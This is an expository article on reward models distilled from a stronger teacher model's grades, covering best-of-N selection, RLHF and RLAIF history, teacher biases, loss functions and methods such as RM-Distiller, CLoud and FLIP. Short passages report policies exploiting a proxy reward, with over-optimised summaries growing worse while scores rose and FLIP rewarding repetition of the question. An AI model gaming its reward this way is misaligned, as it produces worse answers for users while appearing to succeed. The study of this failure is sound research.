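# Reward models trained on a stronger model's judgements, and their use in guiding search and fine-tuning

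## What a distilled reward model is and why it is used

A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score for quality. A distilled reward model gets its training labels from a stronger language model, the teacher, which grades a large collection of answers. The reward model learns to predict these grades. Developers then use the predicted grades to improve the answers that a third model, the policy, writes for users. They can have the policy write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the policy unchanged, or they can fine-tune it to write high-scoring answers on its own. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of distillation as standard practice and attributes this to the cost and difficulty of getting good human labels.

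### One question, three models

Suppose someone asks a small language model why the sky turns red at sunset. The model has 8 billion parameters (8B), the adjustable numbers inside the network. Its output is partly random, so it can draft sixteen different answers. Some are clear, a few contain mistakes, and one goes off topic to discuss the colour of the sea. A 3B reward model scores each draft, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This procedure is called best-of-N, here with N equal to 16. The reward model learned from answers that a 70B model, the teacher, had graded earlier. The teacher is not used when choosing among the drafts.

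The teacher itself could have picked the draft by acting as an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades answers in text, often after some reasoning, with or without written criteria. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of evaluator by their output. A "discriminative" reward model maps the text directly to a number, while a "generative" one writes a critique that contains or implies the score. Most distilled reward models are discriminative.

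The same scores can also drive reinforcement learning. The policy drafts answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly PPO or GRPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make better-scored answers more probable. Over many rounds, the policy can move far from the original, and this distance is usually measured by the KL divergence. To compute it, each answer sampled from the trained policy is given a ratio, its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the original, and the logarithms of these ratios are averaged. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and large when the trained policy favours answers the original would almost never have produced.

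Whichever route developers take, they maximise a proxy reward, a learned estimate of quality that rests on several approximations. Human raters judge quality imperfectly, the teacher only partly agrees with human raters, and the reward model only partly reproduces the teacher's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the second approximation as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does. How closely the two probabilities match, and how the AI's bias affects the downstream policy, are empirical questions.

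### From human comparisons to AI grades

Learning a reward from judgements first became prominent in robotics and games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players on goals that nobody could write as a formula. Asking a person to reward every action would have been impractical, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Instead, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better of each pair. A network learned to predict their choices by scoring the clips, and the agent trained with those scores as its reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a new behaviour such as a backflip. The scores worked like Elo ratings in chess, in that a wider gap between two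 clips meant a higher predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. Many reward models for language still work this way.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to text. The team collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them and fine-tuned a policy with PPO. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3B policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. The team also subtracted a KL divergence penalty from the reward, which keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

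Until then, people had supplied the labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to label harmlessness. The model received a prompt, two responses and a principle from a short written list, and answered a multiple-choice question about which response fitted the principle better. About ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels that the older method typically needed, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human harmlessness labels. Bai and colleagues described "distilling" the model's reading of the principles into a reward model, and called the approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

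A year later, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used a teacher much larger than the policy. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 compared pairs of answers, and both the reward model and the policy started from the smallest version. On summarisation, human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the model it started from 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The team estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

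UltraFeedback, a public dataset, is the case closest to the sunset example. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to grade the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale. They trained a 13B reward model on these grades and some older preference data, mostly from people, then used it to choose among drafts from a 13B policy. A single draft beat the answer of an older OpenAI model 76.5% of the time. The draft the reward model chose won 84.6% of the time when it had two to choose from, and 91.5% when it had sixteen.

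GPT-4 also judged that comparison, so the rise mainly shows that the reward model had learned GPT-4's preferences. Cui and colleagues did check GPT-4's judgements against people's. On 400 pairs of answers, GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. When they compared the version fine-tuned with PPO against rival models, its average win rate was 64.3% with human raters, close to the 67.3% with GPT-4 as judge. With Claude 3, a model from another company, it was 76.1%. A teacher model's grades therefore carry information about human preference, along with the teacher's own biases.

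Commercial systems have since adopted this approach. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system whose developers train a reward model on a language-model judge's three-grade verdicts, a step they call "reward distillation". They then use the reward model's scores to fine-tune the policy with GRPO.

### Why copy the teacher

The main reason is the cost of each score. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. Sixteen answers of 500 tokens make 8,000 tokens, which gives these figures for the sunset question:

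| Step | Model size | Operations | Relative to drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy drafts 16 answers | 8B | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Reward model scores them | 3B | 0.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4 |
| Teacher reads them | 70B | 11 × 10¹⁴ | 9 |
| Teacher reads them and writes 500 tokens about each | 70B | 22 × 10¹⁴ | 18 |

Choosing a draft takes less than half as much compute as writing the drafts if the reward model does it, and nine times as much if the teacher does, even before the teacher writes any reasoning. This estimate assumes a dense teacher, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models activate only a fraction of theirs, which narrows the gap. The estimate also leaves out the delay added when a judge writes out its reasoning, since a model can read a finished answer in one parallel pass but must write its own text token by token.

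Measurements on real systems support this. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a 32B model wrote 32 solutions to each problem from a mathematics competition, using an average of 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem. Scoring the solutions with a 1.5B reward model took 4.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 2% of that. One pass by a judge that reasons in writing took 3.1 × 10¹⁶, about 76 times as much as the reward model and more than writing the solutions. The reward model was trained on checked answers rather than a teacher's grades, but the source of the labels doesn't affect the compute needed to run it.

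Copying the teacher takes extra computation at the start. If the 70B teacher grades as many answers as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, at 500 tokens each, the grading takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training the 3B reward model for one pass adds around a tenth of that. At the savings in the table, the reward model makes up for this computation after some 19,000 questions. A busy service reaches that number quickly, but a single fine-tuning run may not save enough. The PPO run of Cui and colleagues used about 41,000 answers (80 rounds of 512), a sixth of the number that GPT-4 had graded. A run of that size saves computation only if the grades are reused for further runs or other policies, which is one reason to publish such a dataset.

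Since the teacher grades the training data only once, developers can also afford a better one. Lee and colleagues found that the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with human preferences on summaries 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for a mid-sized one and 62.7% for the smallest. They could use the largest because they did not have to run it during reinforcement learning. Grading may become cheaper still. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) replaced GPT-4's labels on 20,000 pairs of answers with those of 80 automatically written programs, and 3B reward models trained on the programs' labels scored about four points higher on an outside benchmark than those trained on GPT-4's.

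Distilled reward models vary widely in how much of the teacher's judgement they lose. Zhou and colleagues tested evaluators on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one is known to be better. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, scored 82.4, and an untrained 3B model in the same role scored 57.3. Training the 3B model on GPT-4o's bare preferences raised its score to 70.3, closing about half the gap, and a richer use of the same teacher raised it to 79.5. Small models can still score highly. On *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor test, an 8B reward model scored 84.1, compared with 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5 for Claude Opus 4, both leading models of that year. The reward models in *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) have as few as 400 million parameters and compete with models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety, though they do worse on ordinary conversation.

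Asking the judge directly can still be the better choice where it is practical. Lee and colleagues compared two summarisation policies that used the same small AI labeller. One was trained against a reward model distilled from the labeller's preferences, the other against scores the labeller gave to each new answer. Human raters preferred the first policy to the starting model 68% of the time and the second 74%, and in a direct comparison they chose the second 60% of the time. But the labeller was no larger than the reward model, so distillation saved almost no compute. With a 70B teacher, it would save much more, which could justify some loss in quality.

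### Two other ways to learn from a teacher

The word "distillation" more often refers to methods that involve no reward model. In the simplest one, the teacher writes answers and the policy trains to reproduce them. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) traces this method to work by Kim and Rush in 2016. It gives the developer a better policy but nothing that can rank the policy's drafts. It also needs a teacher that can produce good answers, whereas a grader only has to recognise them. Christiano and colleagues proposed learning from comparisons partly because people can often recognise a behaviour that they could not demonstrate.

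The other method, which goes back to Hinton and colleagues in 2015, trains the policy to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the current "on-policy" form, in which the policy writes an answer and both models then compute their probabilities at every position in it. This gives a training signal for each token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole answer, as *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes. However, the teacher must run throughout training, and the developer needs its probabilities, which a closed commercial model may not provide. Any teacher that answers prompts can supply grades, because they are plain text.

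### What the scores depend on

How far a developer can rely on a distilled reward model depends partly on what it inherits from its starting model. Developers build it from an existing language model, and the teacher's grades only adjust what that model already contains. Malik and colleagues found that starting models yield reward models with different strengths even when they come from the same family, and that reinforcement learning can work less well when the reward model and the policy come from different lineages.

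A distilled reward model's scores also stop being valid for text too unlike the questions and answers the teacher graded, though the model still returns an equally definite number. Fine-tuning routinely produces such text because the policy changes while the reward model stays fixed. Lee and colleagues describe this as the reward model going "stale".

When a search or a training run maximises a reward model's scores, it favours any answer that the model overrates. In an early example, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies against one reward model, each optimised more strongly than the one before. Human raters at first liked the summaries better, then worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

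## Turning a teacher's judgements into a reward model

A distilled reward model can learn only what the teacher's labels contain. The teacher can score each answer, choose the better of two answers or write a critique, and each format leaves out part of the teacher's judgement. The developer then picks a loss, the number that training reduces, and this choice determines how strongly each label changes the reward model.

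### Scores, choices and critiques

Single scores are the easiest labels to reuse. Once the teacher has scored sixteen drafts about the red sky in sixteen calls, any two of them can serve as a training pair, whereas comparing every draft with every other would take 120 calls. But scores from separate calls are comparable only if the grader applies the same standard each time. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, mixed labels from people and several language models, and could not hold them all to one scale. They asked for choices between two answers instead, although they cite evidence that scoring answers singly works better. Choices don't require a common scale, but they don't record how much better the winner was.

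Scores also lose information through rounding. A teacher grading from 1 to 10 usually writes a whole number, so many answers tie. Before writing the number, however, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and these probabilities contain a finer score. If p(x) is the probability of the number x, rescaled so that the allowed numbers add up to one, the expected score is

s = Σ x · p(x)

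Suppose the teacher predicts a draft's grade with a probability of 0.2 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8. The expected score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. For another draft it might put 0.3 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.2 on 8, which gives 6.9. The most probable grade is 7 for both drafts, so only the expected score distinguishes them.

*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that the rounding matters most when the scores drive training. Two proof steps that deserve 3.6 and 4.4 both round to 4, so the policy gets no extra reward for moving from the first to the second. Asking the teacher for decimals isn't a neat fix, because "3.8" takes three tokens and the probability of the first token, "3", covers every score from 3.0 to 3.9. Some models also split "10" into two tokens, which is a reason to prefer a single-digit scale.

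Closed models may hide their token probabilities. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) estimates them by sampling about 100 grades for the same answer and taking the mean. For the distribution that gave 7.1, the standard error is 0.07 with 100 samples and 0.22 with ten, so a ten-sample mean would often fail to distinguish 7.1 from 6.9. Averaging also doesn't correct a model's general bias toward certain numbers. To detect that bias, *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) compares the whole distribution with a target. For a true score of 3.7, the target assigns a probability of 0.3 to 3 and 0.7 to 4.

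A critique holds the most information of the three formats, but a model that outputs one number cannot learn from text directly. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) describes a method called SynRM, which gives the reward model the critique as input along with the answer. For a reward model trained from a 7B model, critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised all five test scores, while critiques by a 7B chat model lowered three of them. SynRM needs a new critique for every new answer, so a good critic has to keep running after training, which removes much of the saving that distillation was meant to bring. A teacher can also use any of the three formats to judge a single step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

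### Errors that enter with the labels

A teacher's choice can depend on the order in which it reads the answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave four LLM judges pairs of summaries of 200 Guardian science articles and showed each pair in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, on 24% to 53% of pairs. A judge choosing at random would do this on half the pairs. The pairs were difficult because the summaries had nearly the same length and content. The favoured position also changed with the layout of the prompt, and in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout it was the one next to the article.

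*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in five languages, found that judges favoured the answer shown first in every language and on every criterion it tested. Averaged over the judges, verdicts on overall quality stayed the same in 70.3% of comparisons when the two answers were swapped. If the developer randomises the order of the answers, these errors are mostly noise, but if one model's answers always come first, the reward model learns to prefer that model's style.

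Length is harder to deal with, because longer answers are sometimes better. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, though the average difference was only 13 to 14 words. The team then limited each summary to a tenth of its article's length, using a program that counted words and sent drafts back for revision, and the longer one won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have reflected better summaries, since a longer summary can hold more facts. *PRIMEAPE* addresses this problem by comparing the judges' preference for length with people's. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while two small judges favoured them slightly less.

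Teachers can also overrate models trained on their own text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts and fine-tuned small "student" models on each set of answers. All three teachers then judged the students against each other. The leakage score measures the percentage by which a teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two teachers' win rates for that student. If a student wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other, the first rate is a fifth above the 50% average, which gives a score of 20%. The published score averages this excess over the two teachers' students.

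The effect varies a great deal with the pair of models. On a set of hard questions, the leakage score between GPT-4o and Gemini was 28.7% for 7B students and 37.1% for 14B students, while the score between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. Li and colleagues found that the smallest students within a model family produced the most leakage, and suggest that small models mainly pick up features that recur constantly, such as formatting. The bias also grew with the share of training text that came from the related model. Zarei and colleagues, by contrast, found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120B, which both wrote and judged summaries in their study.

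Leakage matters for distillation because developers often fine-tune a policy on a teacher's answers and then have the same teacher grade it. The teacher may overrate habits that the policy copied from it, and a reward model trained on its grades would keep rewarding those habits. Grading with a teacher from another model family reduces this risk.

The usual check for order bias is to ask for each comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and keep only pairs where the two verdicts agree. This doubles the number of calls. Zarei and colleagues also let the judges answer "equal" and had them reflect on each criterion before deciding. Together, these two changes cut order disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight settings. Liu and colleagues randomised the order, sampled several verdicts from each model and combined the verdicts of several models, so that no single model's bias decided a label.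 However, consistent verdicts can still be wrong. A judge that always picks the longer answer passes every swap test, and combining several models that all favour longer answers does not correct the bias. Only a sample of labels from people, or from some other trusted source, can expose errors the judges share.

### Two losses

Most reward models learn from pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If the reward model gives the winning answer a score r_w and the losing one r_l, the predicted chance that the winner is better is

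σ(r_w − r_l) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_w − r_l))

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, −log σ(r_w − r_l). It is small when the reward model scores the teacher's choice well above the alternative, and it grows as that gap shrinks and then reverses. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it.

Margin regression uses the teacher's scores as well as its ranking. It subtracts the teacher's margin between the two answers from the reward model's gap and squares the result. Suppose the reward model scores the winner 0.8 above the loser in each of two pairs, which corresponds to a 69% chance for the winner. The teacher's margin is 3 points in one pair and only 1 point in the other. In the following table, d is the reward model's gap and m is the teacher's margin.

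| Loss | Formula | Teacher's margin 3 | Teacher's margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log σ(d) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | −log σ(d − m) | 2.31 | 0.80 |
| Margin regression | (d − m)² | 4.84 | 0.04 |

The slope of the loss determines the size of each correction. Under Bradley-Terry, the slope is 0.31 for both pairs, so both get the same correction. Under margin regression, it is 4.4 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second, so the first gets a much larger correction.

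The losses also differ once the gap is too wide. If the reward model separates the second pair by 2 points, Bradley-Terry still has a loss of 0.13 and keeps pushing the scores apart, because no finite gap brings the loss to zero. Margin regression pulls the gap back towards 1. Margin regression also limits the damage from near-ties, where the teacher's verdict may depend only on the order of the answers. If the verdict is wrong by a margin of 0.1, the target gap is only 0.2 away from the correct one, whereas Bradley-Terry treats the verdict as a full reversal. However, margin regression relies on the size of the teacher's scores. If the teacher mistakenly gives a 9 instead of a 6, the error is large, and squaring makes it larger.

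Adding a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss is the older compromise, and it has brought modest gains. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 sort pairs into four grades of preference, from barely better to distinctly superior. Adding margins based on these grades raised a reward model's accuracy from 64.26% to 65.56% on the pairs GPT-4 had graded, and from 60.77% to 61.68% on the wider test set. Zhou and colleagues later compared the losses with GPT-4o as the teacher. On RewardBench, plain Bradley-Terry scored 70.3, Bradley-Terry with a margin scored 70.4, and margin regression scored 72.7.

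### RM-Distiller

Margin regression is one of three parts of RM-Distiller, a method Zhou and colleagues developed to learn more from a teacher than which answer in a pair it prefers. They trained their reward model from the 3B version of Qwen2.5, using either GPT-4o or the open model Qwen3-14B as the teacher. They drew 10,000 samples from a public preference dataset. In the main experiment, they kept only the instructions and had four open models with 7B to 9B parameters write new answers. The teacher graded two answers to each instruction side by side, from 1 to 10 and without explanation, and the answer with the higher grade was treated as the better one. Training the reward model took about three GPU hours.

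Answers from two different models tend to differ in length, layout and tone as well as quality, and a reward model can learn to score answers by any of these. RM-Distiller therefore adds pairs of nearly identical answers. The teacher writes its own answer to the instruction, explains why the rejected answer is worse, and then corrects the rejected answer with as few changes as possible. In one example, the instruction asks how to get the last element of a list in Python, and the rejected answer recommends L[0], which returns the first element. The teacher changes L[0] to L[-1] and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.

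Such pairs are hard to score because a teacher often gives two nearly identical answers the same grade. Zhou and colleagues anchored the corrected answer's score by showing the teacher the rejected answer's score and the discussion of its faults, then asking it to score the correction on the same scale. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, margin regression alone reached 75.7 on RewardBench. Adding the rewritten pairs with ordinary scores gave 75.8, and adding them with anchored scores gave 78.7, so nearly all the benefit of the rewriting depended on anchoring the scores. However, the teacher knows that it is grading its own correction and may exaggerate the improvement.

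The last part protects what the starting model knows about language, which training on scores alone can erode. It draws on earlier work on regularising a reward model's hidden states, its internal representation of the text. The reward model keeps its ability to generate text and continues to practise on the teacher's answers. The total loss is

L = (1 − α − β) · L_margin + α · L_text + β · L_KL

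where L_text is low when the model gives the teacher's answer a high probability, and L_KL is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. The KL term requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a shared vocabulary, so it was available with Qwen3-14B but not with GPT-4o. The best setting for both weights was 0.2. With GPT-4o, raising α to 0.3 lowered the RewardBench score to 76.0, slightly below the 76.8 reached with no language term at all.

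Adding the parts one at a time raised the RewardBench score with GPT-4o from 70.3 for plain Bradley-Terry to 72.7 with margin regression, 76.8 with rewritten pairs and 79.5 with the language term. With Qwen3-14B, the scores were 71.8, 75.7, 78.7 and 80.2. Zhou and colleagues chose between settings using the same benchmarks they used for the final results, so about the last point of improvement may be due to luck in that choice.

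The next table compares the finished reward models with their teachers, which acted as LLM judges on the same pairs. RM-Bench tests whether an evaluator can disregard style. EvalBiasBench contains pairs designed to trigger known biases, and IFBench tests whether an evaluator can identify which answer followed the instructions.

| Test | Teacher | Bradley-Terry only | RM-Distiller | Teacher itself |
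|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | GPT-4o | 70.3 | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| RewardBench | Qwen3-14B | 71.8 | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| RM-Bench | GPT-4o | 55.9 | 61.1 | 67.6 |
| RM-Bench | Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| EvalBiasBench | GPT-4o | 30.0 | 57.5 | 70.0 |
| EvalBiasBench | Qwen3-14B | 47.5 | 63.8 | 75.0 |
| IFBench | GPT-4o | 50.2 | 57.9 | 50.8 |
| IFBench | Qwen3-14B | 52.5 | 57.7 | 54.2 |

On average, the reward model beats both teachers at checking instructions and trails them elsewhere, but results vary within these averages. On RewardBench, the reward model distilled from GPT-4o scored 87.4 on reasoning questions, compared with 75.1 for GPT-4o, but only 51.1 on the harder conversations, compared with 70.7 for GPT-4o.

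A student can beat its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are scattered, because thousands of labels average them out. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all point the same way, and length bias is the clearest case. On the length questions in EvalBiasBench, GPT-4o was right 44.1% of the time, the plain Bradley-Terry model 5.9% and RM-Distiller 17.7%. The bias was considerably worse in both students than in the teacher. The untrained 3B model, prompted as a judge, scored 20.6%. The pattern is similar on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. GPT-4o scored 48.2%, Bradley-Terry 13.6% and RM-Distiller 32.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so both reward models usually prefer the worse answer when its style is more attractive.

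Zhou and colleagues also ran a version that kept the dataset's original answers and high-quality labels but used only the pairs where the teacher agreed with the label. RM-Distiller reached 83.6 on RewardBench with GPT-4o as the teacher and 84.5 with Qwen3-14B, about a point above each teacher. It still scored below both teachers on RM-Bench.

When the team cut the data to 1,000 instructions, plain Bradley-Terry training with GPT-4o fell to 50.3 on RewardBench, no better than guessing, while RM-Distiller held at 76.1. With Qwen3-14B the figures were 64.6 and 76.4. RM-Distiller did better with 1,000 instructions than Bradley-Terry had with 10,000. However, this comparison leaves out the teacher's work. For each instruction, RM-Distiller has the teacher write an answer, correct another and score the correction, which gives it extra pairs to train on. The method is therefore better suited to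 developers who lack good instructions than to those with little money to spend on the teacher.

The method also adapted well to a new language. With 10,000 Arabic instructions and Qwen3-14B as the teacher, it reached 85.4% on an Arabic test set, compared with 72.2% for Bradley-Terry. The best general-purpose reward models in the comparison, which had 8B parameters, reached 83.2%.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with each reward model distilled from GPT-4o to see whether the better scores produced a better policy. They measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The win rate was 8.9% before reinforcement learning. With prompts from one dataset, PPO raised it to 14.3% using the Bradley-Terry model and 16.9% using RM-Distiller, while GRPO raised it to 17.9% and 20.1%, respectively. With a second set of prompts, RM-Distiller led by 2.4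 points with PPO and 1.9 with GRPO. On FollowBench, which sets several requirements at once, it led by about 1.6 points with either algorithm.

GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge in these tests, so the policy may have gained partly by matching GPT-4o's preferences. A trial in online customer service used human judges instead. Five experts scored 1,000 answers from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.1 before reinforcement learning, 3.4 after it with the Bradley-Terry model and 3.5 with RM-Distiller. Most of the improvement came from using a distilled reward at all, and the better distillation method added 0.1 points.

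### Reward models that write before they score

A scalar reward model scores an answer in a single pass, without generating any reasoning first. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLoud, a reward model that writes a critique of the answer and then uses it to score the answer. Unlike SynRM, CLoud writes the critique itself, so it can work without the teacher after training.

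A 405B Llama model first chooses the better of two answers to each prompt and writes a critique of both. The smaller model learns to imitate these critiques, then writes its own for all the training answers. A scoring layer learns from the smaller model's critiques with the Bradley-Terry loss, while that model continues to train on writing critiques. Using its own critiques is important because the scoring layer will receive them in use. When Ankner and colleagues trained the layer on the teacher's critiques instead, accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points for an 8B model and 3.03 points for a 70B model.

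CLoud scored higher on RewardBench than scalar models trained on the same pairs, by 4.65 points at 8B and 5.84 at 70B. The gain was smaller when the models had to choose the best of sixteen answers, where CLoud improved the win rate by 1.84 points at 8B and 0.89 at 70B. The 405B model that judged those wins had also supplied the training labels. Averaging the scores from up to sixteen critiques helped only on reasoning questions, by less than a point, and mainly when the answers were one or two sentences long.

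Zhou and colleagues got a different result when they trained CLoud on their own 10,000 samples. With GPT-4o as the teacher, CLoud scored 64.2 on RewardBench, below the 70.3 of a plain scalar model, while SynRM, which receives critiques from the teacher, scored 75.4. The most likely explanation is that a 3B model with little training writes poor critiques and then relies on them. Writing a critique before scoring seems to help only when the model can already write good ones.

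More accurate judgements do not guarantee a better policy either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on test pairs, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched experiments, according to a learned gold judge. The exception had the smallest policy, and the difference there could be due to chance. The verdict-only judges were trained by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. They do suggest that the verdict-only judge, which needs less compute, is a sensible default for training a policy.

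*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLIP, a method that gets a reward from a small model without asking it to judge the answer. FLIP gives the model only the answer and prompts it for the instruction that would most plausibly have produced it. The reward is the word overlap between the model's version and the real instruction, measured by the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

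If the instruction is "Why does the sky turn red at sunset?", the model might guess "Explain why the sky is red at sunset" from a good draft. Both have eight words and share six, so the reward is 12/16, or 0.75. From the draft about the sea, it might guess "Describe the colour of the sea", which shares one word with the instruction, so the reward is 2/14, or 0.14. The small model needs no training and no labels from a teacher. Wang and colleagues say this works because small models are better at generating text than at checking it.

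Across 13 models of 8B parameters or fewer, FLIP averaged 34.5 on four parts of RewardBench 2, where the evaluator must pick the best of four answers and guessing scores 25. The same models prompted as judges averaged 17.3 when they scored answers singly and 21.0 when they ranked all four at once. Most of FLIP's advantage came from questions that test whether answers stay on topic, where it scored 59.6. On factual accuracy, mathematics and precise instructions it scored between 23.3 and 27.9, close to guessing. These low scores follow from the method, because the question can usually be inferred even from a wrong answer.

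FLIP also worked as a reward for training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B policy with GRPO. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6 with a 1.7B FLIP model, and to 63.5 when the same 1.7B model scored answers as a judge. With a 4B model, the averages were 64.9 with FLIP and 64.1 with the judge. FLIP cannot handle requests that a model should refuse, because a good refusal may reveal little of the request. Repeating the question in an answer can also raise its reward, but FLIP was still more robust than the prompted judges when the researchers inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into bad answers.

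Wang and colleagues left trained reward models out of their main comparison, since those need labels. Liu and colleagues' results on the same benchmark fill the gap. Both teams used the 0.6B version of Qwen3, with these scores:

| RewardBench 2 category | FLIP, no training | Trained scalar model |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 65.7 | 79.4 |
| Factual accuracy | 28.4 | 58.2 |
| Precise instructions | 24.6 | 40.0 |
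| Mathematics | 26.3 | 71.6 |

When labels are available, training a scalar model is clearly better than using FLIP, even at this size. FLIP is useful when there are no labels and the main concern is that answers drift off topic.

Scalar models trained on good data also compare well with much larger models that reason in writing. Liu and colleagues' 8B scalar model scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, while a 32B reward model that reasons before judging scored 83.9. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, the 8B model scored 80.0, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 86.2 at its highest reasoning effort. The 8B model did better on knowledge questions (76.6 to 67.5) but much worse on code (78.6 to 100), where checking an answer means working through it.

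### How many labels, and who checks them

Liu and colleagues used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and concentrated on improving the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, many of them labelled by language models, and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people used search engines and code execution to verify a small set of labels, and language models labelled a larger set after seeing similar pairs that people had verified. The team trained a reward model on the larger set and tested it on the verified one. They then looked for new pairs resembling those it got wrong and sent them for labelling. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

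The second stage was fully automated. One filter kept any pair whose existing label agreed with the current reward model and sent the rest to language models for a new judgement. Another kept a pair if its label agreed with both a reward model trained only on verified pairs and at least one other evaluator.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the team's starting model. With curation, scores kept rising as the team added data, and 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70B parameters. The team also recovered some discarded pairs by reversing labels that their checks contradicted. Adding these pairs back raised the 8B model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

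Who curated the data also mattered. In a controlled test on the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples that people had verified added 0.9 points over using the models alone. Annotators with written guidelines and outside tools improved the starting model by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers.

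These results seem to conflict with RM-Distiller, which gained nine points over Bradley-Terry using a language model alone. The starting points explain much of the difference. Liu and colleagues began with a reward model already trained on good data and tested whether using a language model to filter more pairs of the same kind could improve it. For RM-Distiller, Zhou and colleagues began with an ordinary chat model and had the teacher create new pairs and grade their differences, which adds information that filtering cannot. Liu and colleagues also say that the limits of their judges may have caused the 0.1-point result.

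Verified labels also helped RM-Distiller. When Zhou and colleagues used the dataset's original answers and labels, the full method scored 4.1 points higher on RewardBench with GPT-4o and 4.3 points higher with Qwen3-14B. The answers changed along with the labels, so the labels may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that a modest amount of careful human checking improves a reward model in ways that more machine labels do not.

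## How the starting model shapes the reward model

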